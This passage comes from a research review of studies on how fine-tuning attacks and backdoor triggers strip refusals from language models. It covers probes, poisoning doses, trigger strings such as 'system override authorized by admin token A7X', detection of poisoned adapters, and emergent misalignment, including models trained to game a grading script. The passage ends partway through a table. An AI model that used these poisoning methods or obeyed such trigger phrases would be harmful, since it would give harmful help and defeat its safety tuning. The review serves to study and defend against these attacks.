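Chua and colleagues then trained models to raise the two signals together on harmful prompts. This cut the average success rate of jailbreaks more than fourfold, which suggests that the link between the signals matters. But the training also used ordinary refusals as example answers, which could explain some of the improvement.

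### What survives harmful fine-tuning

A fine-tuning attack changes the weights, so it could erase the harmfulness signal as well as its link to refusal. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples without a trigger. The models began to answer held-out harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores hardly changed. They also report similar results for the refusal signal, which are harder to reconcile with the view that the trigger switches refusal off. If the refusal signal survives in a model that has stopped refusing, either fine-tuning disrupts a later step between that signal and the answer, or these measurements miss what controls the answer.

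*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* reports a similar gap in three models tested on code-related requests. After harmful fine-tuning, attacks succeeded on 97% to 98% of a set of harmful requests, yet probes in the late layers still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.97. The information was still there, but because the researchers trained new probes after the attack, it may have been in a different form from the one the original model used.

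In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on six safety-tuned models. They trained a probe on each model, then applied it unchanged after an attack with 100 harmful examples had removed nearly all refusals. For comparison, they measured how well simple word counts separate the same prompts and how well probes work on models that never had safety tuning.

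| What the reading uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts only | 0.834–0.846 |
| Three models without safety tuning | 0.907–0.944 |
| Safety-tuned versions of those models | 0.946–0.976 |
| Six attacked models, with the original probes | 0.750–0.995 |

The original probes beat word counts in 67 of 72 measurements, so the attack had not removed the signal. But word counts alone separate these prompts quite well, which makes the prompts a weak test of whether a model represents harm or just the vocabulary that goes with it.

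The attack also preserved the probe's ranking of prompts better than their scores. With its original cut-off between harmful and harmless, the probe classified no more than 60% of prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 measurements. The attack had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, often far enough to put most of them on the same side of the cut-off. If the model's later layers also respond to a fixed level of the signal, they may no longer distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though a researcher can still separate them by adjusting the cut-off.

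Lee and colleagues also replaced the attacked model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time, for both the prompt and the whole reply. From a certain depth onwards, this made the attacked model refuse again, while substituting activations from a harmless prompt had almost no effect. The attacked model's later layers could therefore still turn the right internal state into a refusal.

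The researchers then repeated the attack with every layer up to that depth frozen (18 of 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B). The refusal rate still fell from 92–96% to 1% or less. The original activations now restored refusal at layers 27 and 28 instead of layer 15.

This experiment is better evidence than any probe that the model still recognises harm. The frozen layers process a prompt exactly as they did before the attack, so they keep whatever they represented about harm, yet the model stops refusing. The experiment also suggests that the link between recognising harm and refusing has no fixed location, since the attack can break it in whichever layers are left unfrozen.

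Some of the answers themselves showed a response to harm. Across the six models with frozen layers, 30% of replies contained no stock refusal but were safe according to a classifier, compared with 7% without freezing. Two thirds of these replies included a legal or ethical warning.

Freezing did help some models keep refusing with only a few harmful examples. On Llama, it worked with 10 examples but failed with 25. The defence in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* acts on the reply instead. During fine-tuning, it keeps the probabilities of the reply's first token close to the original model's and trains the model on complete refusals. The two parts worked better together than either alone, lowering the average attack success rate by 72 percentage points with only 2.7% false refusals on XSTest.

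The same researchers show that protecting the opening is not enough. After one round of harmful fine-tuning, a model assigned at least 90% probability to a refusal opening on 32 harmful requests, but 22 of the replies still turned harmful. When the opening survives without the rest of the refusal, it looks more like a memorised phrase than a response to harm.

### How much safety tuning contributes

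In Lee and colleagues' comparison, models without safety tuning separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as the tuned ones. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, found that the activation of a single neuron largely separated the two kinds of prompt in base Qwen3 models, before any alignment training. This is unsurprising, because people write differently about crimes and household tasks, and representing the difference would help a model predict their text.

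Safety tuning therefore contributes little to the harmfulness signal. This is consistent with the view that the model recognises harm, which requires only that safety tuning link the signal to refusal. It is also consistent with the memorisation view, because a model might represent harm quite well and still learn to refuse based on cruder cues, which are also present in its activations. To decide between the views, we need to know whether safety tuning connected refusal to the harmfulness signal or to the cruder cues.

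To find the weights responsible for refusal, Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-tuned models into matching models without that tuning, then tested the results on requests that only the tuned model had refused. Copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately, transferred much more refusal than copying the attention weights, which move information between tokens. On 30 AdvBench requests, one model refused 27 with the MLP weights and 10 with the attention weights, while the other refused 17 with the MLP weights and none with the attention weights. When they added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches.

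That fits a fairly compact link between refusal and a signal the model already had. But the copied MLP weights don't respond only to harm. With them, the first model also refused 11 of 30 harmless requests that its safety-tuned counterpart wrongly refuses, compared with none when the attention weights were copied.

### A model that learned only to say "Sure"

*The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) reports a triggered attack that taught models to agree without showing them any harmful answers. The training paired the trigger only with the reply "Sure". The researchers then tested the models on new harmful requests that the models had refused before fine-tuning.

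Two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, began almost every reply with "Sure" when the trigger was present, and 60% to 80% of the replies continued with harmful content. Without the trigger, the smaller model gave harmful answers less than 15% of the time. The models could not have learned this content from the fine-tuning data, so they must already have been able to produce it, and the trigger removed whatever had been preventing them.

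This is how a switch would behave, but it doesn't show what the switch controls. A model that had memorised "I cannot" as its opening for certain prompts might also go on to answer if "Sure" replaced those words.

Another version of the experiment suggests that the opening only partly explains the harmful replies. When Tan and colleagues removed all harmful requests from the fine-tuning data, the smaller Llama still learned to say "Sure" almost every time, but only about 20% of its replies to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 5% without the trigger. The same opening led to far fewer harmful replies than when the fine-tuning data included harmful requests. Training on those requests seems to have weakened something else as well, possibly the link between harmfulness and refusal, though the two datasets also differed in other ways.

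GPT-3.5-turbo also learned to say "Sure" almost every time, but it then stopped, and almost none of its replies were harmful. Tan and colleagues suggest that its more extensive safety training had separated agreeing from supplying harmful content. If so, the attack changed the model's opening words without making it cooperate, which would be evidence against the view that refusal depends only on the first few words of a reply.

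Alternatively, GPT-3.5-turbo may just have learned the training answer better than the Llama models did. That answer was one word long, so a model that had learned it thoroughly would output "Sure" and stop, whatever the request. OpenAI's service set its own training schedule for GPT-3.5-turbo, while the Llama models were trained on one pass through the data. Testing harmless requests with the trigger would help to separate these explanations, but the reported results cover only harmful requests. If the model answered harmless requests in full after "Sure" but stopped on harmful ones, it would be responding to harm.

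### Inside the model when the trigger is present

Most internal measurements so far come from attacks without a trigger. A direct test of this view would measure the harmfulness signal in a model fine-tuned with a trigger while the trigger is present, but few studies have measured any internal signal then.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, measured the refusal signal in an attacked Llama-2 model. They used 100 pairs of conversations that ended in the same harmful request and differed in one earlier word, which was either the trigger or an ordinary word. The signal was lower with the trigger in 95 pairs, as expected if the model recognises harm and the trigger switches refusal off.

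However, the average fell only from 71.04 to 67.89, about 4%. We can't say whether that is enough to stop a refusal without knowing how far apart refused and answered requests lie on this scale. Zhang and colleagues also don't report the same comparison for the unattacked model, where the two words might differ slightly too. And because they did not measure harmfulness, we can't tell whether the model still recognised harm.

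A result in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to this view. The researchers compared an attacked Llama-2 model's activations on harmless requests, plain harmful requests and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer, the two harmful groups looked alike. By layers 11 and 21, the triggered requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and at layer 31 they were more similar to harmless requests than to plain harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the trigger misleads the model into processing harmful requests as benign, which would mean that it interferes with the model's recognition of harm.

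Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of a prompt group by whether the model will comply, so triggered requests could resemble harmless ones there simply because the model is about to answer both. This explanation applies only if Li and colleagues' activations reflect that position. The trigger also adds harmless text, which might shift the activations even in a model that hadn't been attacked. Li and colleagues' result is a reason to doubt that recognition survives intact, but it is far from proof that the trigger destroys it.

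Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used a design that deals with the problem of extra text. They compared clean and attacked models, each with and without the trigger. Let g be the margin by which a model favours the attacker's chosen answer over the normal one. The part of the effect that requires both the attack and the trigger is then:

interaction = (g(attacked, trigger) − g(attacked, no trigger)) − (g(clean, trigger) − g(clean, no trigger))

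In attacks that made a Gemma-2-9B model misclassify news articles, this interaction accounted for at least 86.6% of the total shift. The researchers split the activations into many small features and examined the 60 that contributed most. Depending on the trigger, 27 to 35 of these became active mainly when the attacked model received the trigger, while 9 to 19 were normally active and became inactive. In attacks that kept the training labels correct, features with mixed roles were the largest group.

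If refusal works the same way, "switching off" is slightly misleading. The trigger would mostly add a push towards compliance, which could outweigh the normal response to harm without removing it. The comparison with refusal is tentative because these detailed results concern news classification, although Zeng and colleagues also included one dataset of harmful prompts.

Other triggers seem to rely more on mechanisms the model already has. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Lasnier and colleagues found that triggers for switching languages activate many of the same attention components that normally encode the output language. A trigger for compliance might similarly reuse whatever makes a model answer harmless requests. Harmful requests containing the trigger would then resemble harmless ones internally, as Li and colleagues observed, even if the model still recognised the harm.

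## Does the choice of trigger string change the result?

The choice of trigger should matter if safety tuning tied refusal to surface features of prompts, because some strings would interfere with those features more than others. If the trigger instead switches off a general response to harm, any string that stands out from ordinary text should work about equally well once the model has seen enough examples of it. Neither view of refusal strictly requires the result it suggests.

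The most detailed test is in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Lelle attacked a small classifier that labels prompts as either harmless or prompt injections, which are texts that try to make an AI system ignore its instructions. The attacked classifier labels injections as harmless when the trigger is present. The results are direct evidence about how models learn triggers, but only indirect evidence about refusal, because the classifier is not a chat model that refuses requests.

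### Two strings on the same classifier

Lelle built the classifier from Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small language model, by training a LoRA adapter (extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed). The training data were 546 correctly labelled prompts and a varying number of poisoned examples, which were injections with the trigger added and the label "harmless". The attack success rate is the share of 60 held-out injections that the classifier fails to flag when the trigger is present, so each prompt changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points.

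The two triggers were "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", which cites one of the numbered documents that describe how the internet works, and "system override authorized by admin token A7X". Lelle reports that with 25 poisoned examples, the mean success rate was 1.000 for the RFC string and 0.794 for the override string, over three training runs each. The runs differed in their seed, which fixes the random choices in training, including which prompts to poison. The success rates for the override string were 0.817, 0.900 and 0.667.

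Neither string had much effect on classifiers trained without poisoned examples. These classifiers missed at most one of the 60 injections when either string was present. The attacked classifiers were still about 96% accurate on ordinary test prompts, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed either attack.

The figure of 1.000 is uncertain because Lelle's detailed results list only one run of the RFC string at 25 examples. According to a note, the three-run value was partly extrapolated from slightly lower doses. The closest dose with three listed runs is 24 examples, where the mean was 0.939. Using that mean reduces the gap between the strings from 21 points to about 15, a little less than twice its standard error. The RFC string was probably more effective, but there are too few runs to establish by how much.

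The reason for the difference is also unclear. The override string is about twice as long as the RFC string, uses more common words, and looks like a claim of authority instead of a citation. Lelle changed all three at once, so any of them could explain the result. A longer string might spread the same amount of learning over more tokens, and common words might be harder to link to a new behaviour because the model has seen them in many other contexts.

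Prompt injections often include claims of special authority, so the apparent meaning of a phrase about a system override could push the classifier toward the label the attack is meant to suppress. In a chat model, the same phrase could make an attack easier or harder, or have no effect. Even a well-established difference in results between these strings might therefore not carry over to refusal.

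### Why the number of poisoned examples matters

Lelle also varied the number of poisoned examples for the RFC string, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. The table shows the mean success rate and standard deviation over three runs, except where an asterisk marks a single run.

| Poisoned examples | 1.5B: success | 1.5B: spread | 7B: success |
|---|---|---|---|
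| 5 | 0.000* | – | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.017* | – | 0.850 |
| 15 | 0.311 | 0.086 | 0.961 |
| 16 | 0.306 | 0.068 | – |
| 18 | 0.456 | 0.139 | – |
| 20 | 0.728 | 0.171 | 1.000* |
| 21 | 0.789 | 0.155 | – |
| 22 | 0.689 | 0.217 | – |
| 24 | 0.939 | 0.064 | – |
| 50 | 1.000* | – | 1.000* |

On the smaller model, almost all of the increase in attack success comes between 10 and 25 poisoned examples. Beyond that, success is close to its maximum and more examples make little difference.

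String-choice sensitivity can therefore depend heavily on the dose. With 25 examples, the override string did about as well as the RFC string did with 21. Suppose, as a simplification that Lelle did not test, that the override string always needs four more examples than the RFC string. If A(n) is the success rate of the RFC string with n poisoned examples, then:

gap between the strings at n examples = A(n) − A(n − 4)

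With 20 examples, the gap would be 0.728 − 0.306, or about 42 points. With 24, it would be 0.939 − 0.728, or 21 points. With 50, both strings would succeed nearly every time, so the gap would vanish. If one research group used more poisoned examples than another, the two could reach opposite conclusions about whether the choice of string matters, even if they tested the same strings on the same model.

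Alternatively, the override string might have a lower maximum, so some of the gap would remain no matter how many examples the attacker used. Lelle describes the attack's ceiling as dependent on the trigger, but tested the override string at only one dose above zero, which is too few to tell whether the model learns the string more slowly or never learns it as well. A run with 50 examples would help to decide.

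Chance also matters most at intermediate doses. With 22 examples, the standard deviation between runs was 0.217, so two runs with the same string could easily differ by 30 points. The mean fell from 0.789 with 21 examples to 0.689 with 22, which is presumably noise. Differences between strings are likely to be largest at these doses but also hardest to measure, and a comparison based on one run per string would be nearly useless.

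The larger model needed fewer examples. With 15, the attack succeeded 96.1% of the time on the 7B model and 31.1% of the time on the 1.5B model. The same dose can saturate one model and leave another in the range where small differences between strings have large effects. Lelle did not try the override string on the 7B model, so we don't know whether the gap would have closed by 25 examples, though the dose results make that plausible.

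Changing the adapter's rank or the model affected the success rate at least as much as changing the string. Halving the rank, which roughly halves the number of trainable weights, reduced the RFC string's success rate with 25 examples to 0.528. On a different model, Llama 3.2 1B, the same string and number of examples gave a mean success rate of 0.706, with individual runs ranging from about 0.3 to 0.9. If two studies use different strings on different models, a difference in their success rates is therefore very weak evidence about the strings.

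### What the classifiers reacted to

A high success rate shows that the model learned to react to something in the training string, but it doesn't show which part. To find out, Lelle added about 40 other phrases, sorted into categories, to the test injections. The table gives the share of injections that each classifier missed after training with 25 poisoned examples. The Llama ranges cover the two runs in which the attack worked well, and the override-string ranges cover all three runs.

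| Text added to the injection | Qwen 1.5B, RFC string | Llama 1B, RFC string | Qwen 1.5B, override string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact RFC string | 1.00 | 0.90–0.97 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Other RFC citations, with a section number | 0.92 | 0.21–0.26 | 0.01–0.03 |
| RFC citations without a section number | 0.81 | 0.22–0.27 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Other technical standards, with a section number | 0.20 | 0.43–0.48 | 0.00–0.02 |
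| Other technical standards, without one | 0.16 | 0.54–0.59 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Legal citations | 0.03 | 0.45–0.48 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Random rare phrases | 0.03 | 0.19–0.22 | 0.01–0.02 |

The Qwen classifier trained on the RFC string reacted to almost any reference containing "RFC". With 50 poisoned examples, new RFC citations with a section number worked 96% of the time, compared with 17% for citations of other standards in the same format. RFC citations without a section number still worked 90% of the time, while a section number without "RFC" worked 5% of the time. Writing "rfc" in lower case made no difference. These results are strong evidence against Lelle's expectation that the model would learn the general pattern of a technical citation.

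Llama instead learned from the same training string to react to phrases beginning with lower-case "per", whatever they cited. In the two runs where the attack worked well, these phrases succeeded 96% and 89% of the time, while other phrases succeeded 10% and 6% of the time. The original trigger almost never worked when written in capitals. A nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" worked 85% to 90% of the time, because Llama splits that word into pieces, the first of which is "per". The moderate success rates for several kinds of citation in the table are therefore averages over phrases that begin with "per" and phrases that don't.

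The override string produced a third pattern. In the one run Lelle describes in detail, the exact string worked 82% of the time. Changing the final code or replacing "authorized" with "approved" lowered this only to 78%, but capitalizing the whole string lowered it to 42%. Phrases unrelated to the string had almost no effect. Lelle concludes that the model learned a feature spread over several words, perhaps because no single word in the string is rare enough to stand out. That is plausible, but all three variants kept the words "system override", so one of those words could account for most of the effect. Testing shorter pieces of the string would settle this.

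None of these classifiers had memorised the exact string, since a new RFC number did not stop the attack on Qwen and "perfunctory" had an effect on Llama. They were not responding to its meaning either. A citation of another technical standard serves much the same purpose as an RFC citation, while "perfunctory" has nothing to do with citations.

Each model seems to have learned to react to a part of the string that was enough to separate the poisoned examples from the rest. The training data contained no correctly labelled injections with other RFC numbers, so reacting to every "RFC" fitted the data as well as checking the number. Several parts of the string would have been enough, and Lelle cannot explain why Qwen relied on "RFC" and Llama on "per". Near misses in the training data can make a model more selective, as the decoys in Khilar's experiments were meant to do.

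With more poisoned examples, the Qwen classifier also generalized better from the exact trigger string to new RFC citations. With 20 examples, new citations worked about half as often as the exact string (26% against 53%). With 25, they worked 92% as often. Lelle suggests that the model first learns something close to the literal string and later shifts to the simpler "RFC" feature.

A less interesting explanation is that a new RFC number always pushes the model slightly less strongly towards the wrong label than the exact string does. This would make the new number work less often when the exact string barely works, but not when both push much harder than necessary. Saturation can therefore hide a model's preference for the exact trigger, just as it can hide differences between triggers. The measurements come from a single run at each dose, and they don't show steady progress towards the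 broader feature, since new citations worked 64% as often as the exact string with 15 examples but 49% as often with 20.

### How the string affects detection

How easily a tester can discover the attack also depends on what the model reacts to. Lelle added many candidate phrases to injections and checked whether any worked much better than average. When the candidates included other RFC citations but not the exact trigger, this method identified all 30 classifiers in a set attacked with the RFC string and raised no false alarms on four clean ones. Without any RFC citations, it identified 25 of the 30. The five it missed were attacked at the lower doses, at which the attack itself was unreliable.

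For the override string, the same method failed completely when the candidates included nothing similar. The largest gap between one phrase's success and the average over all candidates was 0.019 to 0.031 in the attacked classifiers, compared with 0.029 in a clean one. The average itself was more useful, and exceeded Lelle's threshold in two of the three attacked classifiers. The string with the lower success rate was therefore harder to find, so success rate alone does not fully measure the risk a string poses.

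Lelle also looked for traces of the RFC attack in the adapter's weights, which doesn't require running the model. One statistic perfectly separated attacked from clean adapters on the 1.5B model, but its AUC was only 0.645 on the 7B model, where ordinary variation between seeds was larger than the effect of the poisoned examples.

To locate the effect within the 1.5B model, Lelle replaced the output of one type of component in an attacked classifier, four layers at a time, with the corresponding output from a clean classifier. Doing this for part of the MLP components in layers 18 to 21 reduced attack success from 0.733 to 0.033. Replacing one type of attention output never reduced it below 0.467. The trigger's effect therefore depended mainly on MLP components in the second half of the model.

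Lelle did this for only one classifier, attacked with the RFC string. Repeating it with the override string could show whether different triggers act through the same components. If triggers in a refusing model also did so, that would support the idea that they all operate one switch, although the components might just be where the model determines any answer.

### Triggers compared with other insertions

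*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Three of the attacks add fixed text to the harmful requests in the training data. One adds an irrelevant trigger sentence, another adds an instruction that gives the model a reason to comply, and the third adds a neutral description of the context, which the researchers class as a change of style. Other attacks train on harmful requests with nothing added.

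The harm score runs from 0 to 1. A grading model checks whether the reply is a refusal and, if not, how specific and convincing it is. These are the averages over the 21 models:

| Attack | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| Instruction added | 0.84 |
| Nothing added, all weights trained | 0.82 |
| Nothing added, LoRA adapter trained | 0.81 |
| Trigger sentence added | 0.79 |
| Style text added | 0.76 |
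| Requests and answers translated into French | 0.76 |

The type of inserted text changes the measured harm only slightly. The instruction scored 0.05 higher than the trigger sentence and 0.08 higher than the style text, and it was the most harmful of all the attacks on 14 of the 21 models. Attacks with no inserted text scored between the instruction and the trigger sentence, so most of the harm appears to come from training on harmful answers rather than from the text added to the requests.

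The small differences between insertions may partly reflect how Hossain and colleagues chose their results. They tried 40 training configurations for each combination of model and attack and kept the most harmful one that did not reduce general ability by more than 10%. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst an attacker could do, but it tends to select attacks near saturation, where differences between insertions are likely to be smallest. The differences might have been larger with fewer examples or less training.

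The models could also have learned to comply with every request, whether or not it contained the trigger sentence. All 1,350 training examples in these attacks were harmful, and none showed the model refusing a request that lacked the sentence. The benchmark gives one score for each model and attack, so its figures do not show how much of the harm depended on the sentence. They are better evidence about how thoroughly each attack removes refusals than about the effect of triggers.

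The comparison does not isolate the effect of the inserted text either. The trigger and instruction attacks each added a different opening to the harmful answers, while the style attack added text only to the requests. The attacks therefore also differed in what the model learned to say, and an opening that encourages compliance could explain some of the difference in results. Each kind of insertion had only one wording, so a different trigger sentence might have matched the instruction's effect.

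A higher harm score does not necessarily mean fewer refusals. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the untuned Qwen3-8B scored 0.84 and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.76, although they refused at similar rates, 10% and 12%. The larger model mainly gave more specific and convincing answers. The gap in their scores is as large as the gap between the instruction and the style text, so the kind of insertion might have affected the quality of the answers more than how often the model refused.

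### Other comparisons from 2026

Zhang and colleagues changed only the trigger word in attacks on four chat models. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time in 30 of the 36 combinations of word, model and dose, and the lowest success rate was 73%. This is the most relevant of the 2026 comparisons because it concerns refusal. The lower rates are scattered across models and doses, and each combination has only one reported result, so they could easily be due to chance. The three triggers that *BackdoorLLM* tried on Llama-2-13B-Chat also gave similar results.

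*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) compared four types of trigger, including rare words and a topic. The attacks targeted answers to multiple-choice questions rather than refusal, and success ranged from 86.4% to 99.2% with one run each. A separate experiment in the paper taught models to refuse harmless requests on certain topics, but it did not compare types of trigger.

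### What this can reveal about safety tuning

On chat models that refuse, the choice of trigger seems to make little difference once there are enough poisoned examples. We would expect this if the trigger is a switch. But it also fits the memorisation view, because enough training could replace a stock refusal with compliance whichever string the attacker used, so results with that many examples don't distinguish between the two views.

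A large difference between strings would not by itself support the memorisation view either. The attack on Lelle's classifier changed a label and did not have to overcome any refusal, yet success still varied with the string, the dose and the model. Such variation can arise whenever fine-tuning links a string to a new behaviour, so the same pattern in a refusing model might only mean that some strings are easier to learn than others.

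A control task could separate the two. Researchers could use the same strings and doses to teach a model an unrelated harmless behaviour, such as ending its replies with a particular word, and compare the results with those for refusal:

refusal-specific effect = (difference between two strings when removing refusal) − (difference between the same strings on the control task)

The control would need doses below saturation on both tasks, enough runs to average out chance, and strings matched for length and word frequency. A string that did worse by the same amount on both tasks would just be harder to learn. If it did worse only at removing refusals, safety tuning had probably already given the model some reaction to it. This might happen with a string that resembles the wording of harmful requests, which would suggest that refusal depends partly on wording. None of the studies described here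 included such a control.

Even that result would leave the main question open, because a model could recognise harm in general and also have learned to refuse more often when a prompt contains phrases like "system override", which often accompany attempts to misuse it. Comparing trigger strings can show whether safety tuning tied refusal to certain strings, but not whether refusal depends only on those strings. To test that, researchers have to vary the harmful requests themselves.

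## Does the model learn the exact trigger or its meaning?

A model might react only to the exact trigger it was trained with, or to anything with the same meaning. Lelle's classifiers fit neither description, because they reacted to fragments ("RFC" in one model, "per" in another). The three accounts predict different results:

| Test string | Exact string learned | Fragment learned | Meaning learned |
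|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase that keeps the distinctive words | Fails | Works | Works |
| Paraphrase with no words in common | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Same distinctive words, different meaning | Fails | Works | Fails |

Many tests with rephrased triggers cover only the first row, where a model that reacts to the trigger's meaning behaves the same as one that reacts to a few words left over from the original trigger.

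### A narrow trigger

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless instructions, harmful requests paired with refusals, and harmful requests that contained a three-word trigger and were paired with harmful answers (the poisoned examples). For a given number of poisoned examples, attack success was nearly the same whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The formula they fitted to these results implies that the larger dataset needs only about three more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. GPT-3.5-turbo followed the same pattern but needed more poisoned examples overall.

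The number of poisoned examples therefore mattered much more than their share of the data. That may not be true of every kind of poisoning. According to the forum post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an attack that changes a model's attitude to a subject works as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 and 6,000. Both mixtures are 40% poisoned, and the post concludes that the share determines how well the attack works. But the results would also be the same if 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough.

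Souly and colleagues evaluated one of their Llama models in detail. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. The trigger was narrow but not exact, since a similar but wrong string made the model comply 7% of the time (a near-trigger accuracy of 93%).

It is hard to know how impressive the 93% is, because Souly and colleagues describe the wrong strings only as "similar-looking but distinct" and do not explain in their appendices how they made the strings. Changing one letter of the trigger would be a much harder test than substituting three other Latin words. Neither test would show much about whether the model learns the trigger's meaning, since the trigger has little meaning that another string could share.

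The training examples that pair harmful requests with refusals explain part of this precision. Without them, a model that complied with every harmful request would have fitted the data perfectly. The refusals rule that out because they show the same kind of request without the trigger. But they do not teach the model to ignore similar strings. A model that complied after any odd Latin phrase would still have fitted all the examples, so Llama seems to have learned a narrower rule than the data required.

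We can't tell how many refusals this takes, because Souly and colleagues always used as many refusals as poisoned examples. The refusals may also have made the model more likely to refuse harmless questions. The attacked model refused 39% of the XSTest questions that are harmless but resemble harmful ones, compared with 6% before fine-tuning. However, a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples refused 29%, and with 100 questions the remaining ten-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors.

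In another experiment, they trained Pythia-6.9B, a model without safety tuning, to switch from English to German after the trigger. Every example in the poisoned batches was poisoned, so those batches contained no contrasting examples. The model still behaved normally when there was no trigger, but its near-trigger accuracy fell. When ordinary training resumed, near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly, while attack success declined only slowly. Ordinary text may have taught the model to be more selective, or it may just have weakened the whole reaction a little, which would show up first for strings that barely triggered it.

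### Rephrased triggers

The best-known evidence that models learn a trigger's meaning comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to behave badly in general. Such a model volunteers harm. For example, one model trained on bad medical advice recommended large amounts of stimulants to a bored user. A model that has lost its refusals, by contrast, gives harmful help to people who ask for it. A model could have either problem without the other, so these experiments are better evidence about triggers than about refusal.

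Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen 2.5 14B on bad medical advice. Each prompt ended with an instruction to reply only within start and end tags, and each harmful answer had those tags around it. Saxena then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The standard errors below assume that the 400 replies Saxena reports per condition are independent.

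| Instruction added to the question | Misaligned replies (%) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 21.8 | 2.1 |
| Direct rephrasing ("Wrap your entire response...") | 11.2 | 1.6 |
| Vaguer rephrasing ("Use...") | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| None | Under 0.2 | – |

Rephrasing the trigger roughly halved its effect, a drop of about 11 points, or four times the standard error. The difference between the two rephrasings could easily be due to chance. The standard error understates the true uncertainty, because 50 replies to the same question are not independent observations and Saxena reports no repeated training runs.

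In a second experiment, the training trigger was an instruction to begin the reply with "it looks like a duck". The exact phrase produced misaligned replies 17.5% of the time. The rate was 23.8% for "it quacks like a duck", 17.5% for "it walks like a duck" and 15.0% for "it's probably a duck". Saxena concludes that the model learned the concept and not the wording, and cites the higher rate for "quacks" as a sign that it generalised to duck-related phrases.

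The higher rate for "quacks" may be noise. All the rates in this experiment are multiples of 1.25%, as are those in Saxena's experiments with financial and sports advice. That would be unlikely with 400 replies, but 80 replies would always produce it. If there were 80, the exact phrase led to 14 misaligned replies and "quacks" to 19. The six-point difference would then have a standard error of more than six points.

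A larger problem is that every variant contains the word "duck", and both rephrasings of the first trigger contain the same two tags. We would expect the same results from a model that had learned only a fragment of the trigger. Saxena argues that changing even one character can disable an ordinary backdoor, so a trigger that survives paraphrase must work differently. But Lelle's attack was an ordinary backdoor, and it still worked when the RFC numbers changed, even though the model had no grasp of the trigger's meaning.

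Because the harmful training answers began with a start tag, writing that tag could itself lead the model into a harmful answer. The model would then need to understand the rephrased instruction only well enough to produce the tag. Researchers could check this by comparing misaligned replies with and without tags, or by leaving out the instruction and putting the tag at the start of the reply themselves.

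To test meaning directly, they would need the conditions in the other two rows of the first table. For the duck trigger, one test phrase could describe the bird without using the word "duck" ("it looks like a mallard"), and another could use the word in a different sense ("remember to duck"). An unrelated phrase in the same position would show whether the model reacts to any instruction about how to begin.

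### Same words, different meaning

Some experiments on inoculation prompts come close to this control. An inoculation prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, in the hope that the model will not show it when the prompt is removed. The risk is that the prompt becomes a trigger for that behaviour.

In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, given under the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tests included the same instruction, the models identified themselves as Hitler nearly every time. They also did so at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A model that had learned what the instruction meant should not have reacted to its opposite, so these models may have learned to react to some of the instruction's words instead.

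The reaction also varied greatly between training runs. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in random seed claimed to be Hitler from 0% to 90% of the time. After training with another inoculation prompt, only very close copies of that prompt triggered the reaction. All these tests also included a formatting instruction from the training data, so the models had another cue besides the prompt's wording.

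How closely a prompt must match the trigger also depends on which model wrote the training answers. After training on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt and never under a harmless variant or an opposite prompt. After training on another model's wrong answers, the rate under the exact prompt rose to 21.6%, and the two altered prompts also triggered misaligned replies.

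In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested a similar substitution on Qwen3-8B. The training examples showed a model gaming a task's criteria under a prompt that made passing the grading script its only goal. The altered prompt kept much of the phrasing but told the model to work out what the user really needed. In the two training mixtures with the strongest effect, the model gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time with the original prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. With the altered prompt, the rates were 9.5% and 10.7%, compared with 5.0% for the untrained model.

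Relative to the untrained model, the altered prompt retained between two fifths and half of the original's effect. Saxena found a similar result for rephrasings that kept the meaning. If changing an instruction's goal weakens it no more than rewording it does, the shared words probably account for much of the effect. The comparison is loose, though, because the models and training data differ, and Clarke and colleagues' two prompts still share some meaning.

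### Fragments, order and synonyms

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, took a trigger apart. They trained small models to classify sentiment and toxicity, with "James Bond" as the trigger for a wrong label. These are the results for LLaMA 3.2-3B when "James Bond" was the only trigger in training:

| Text added to the input | Attack success (%) |
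|---|---|
| "James Bond" | 86.8 |
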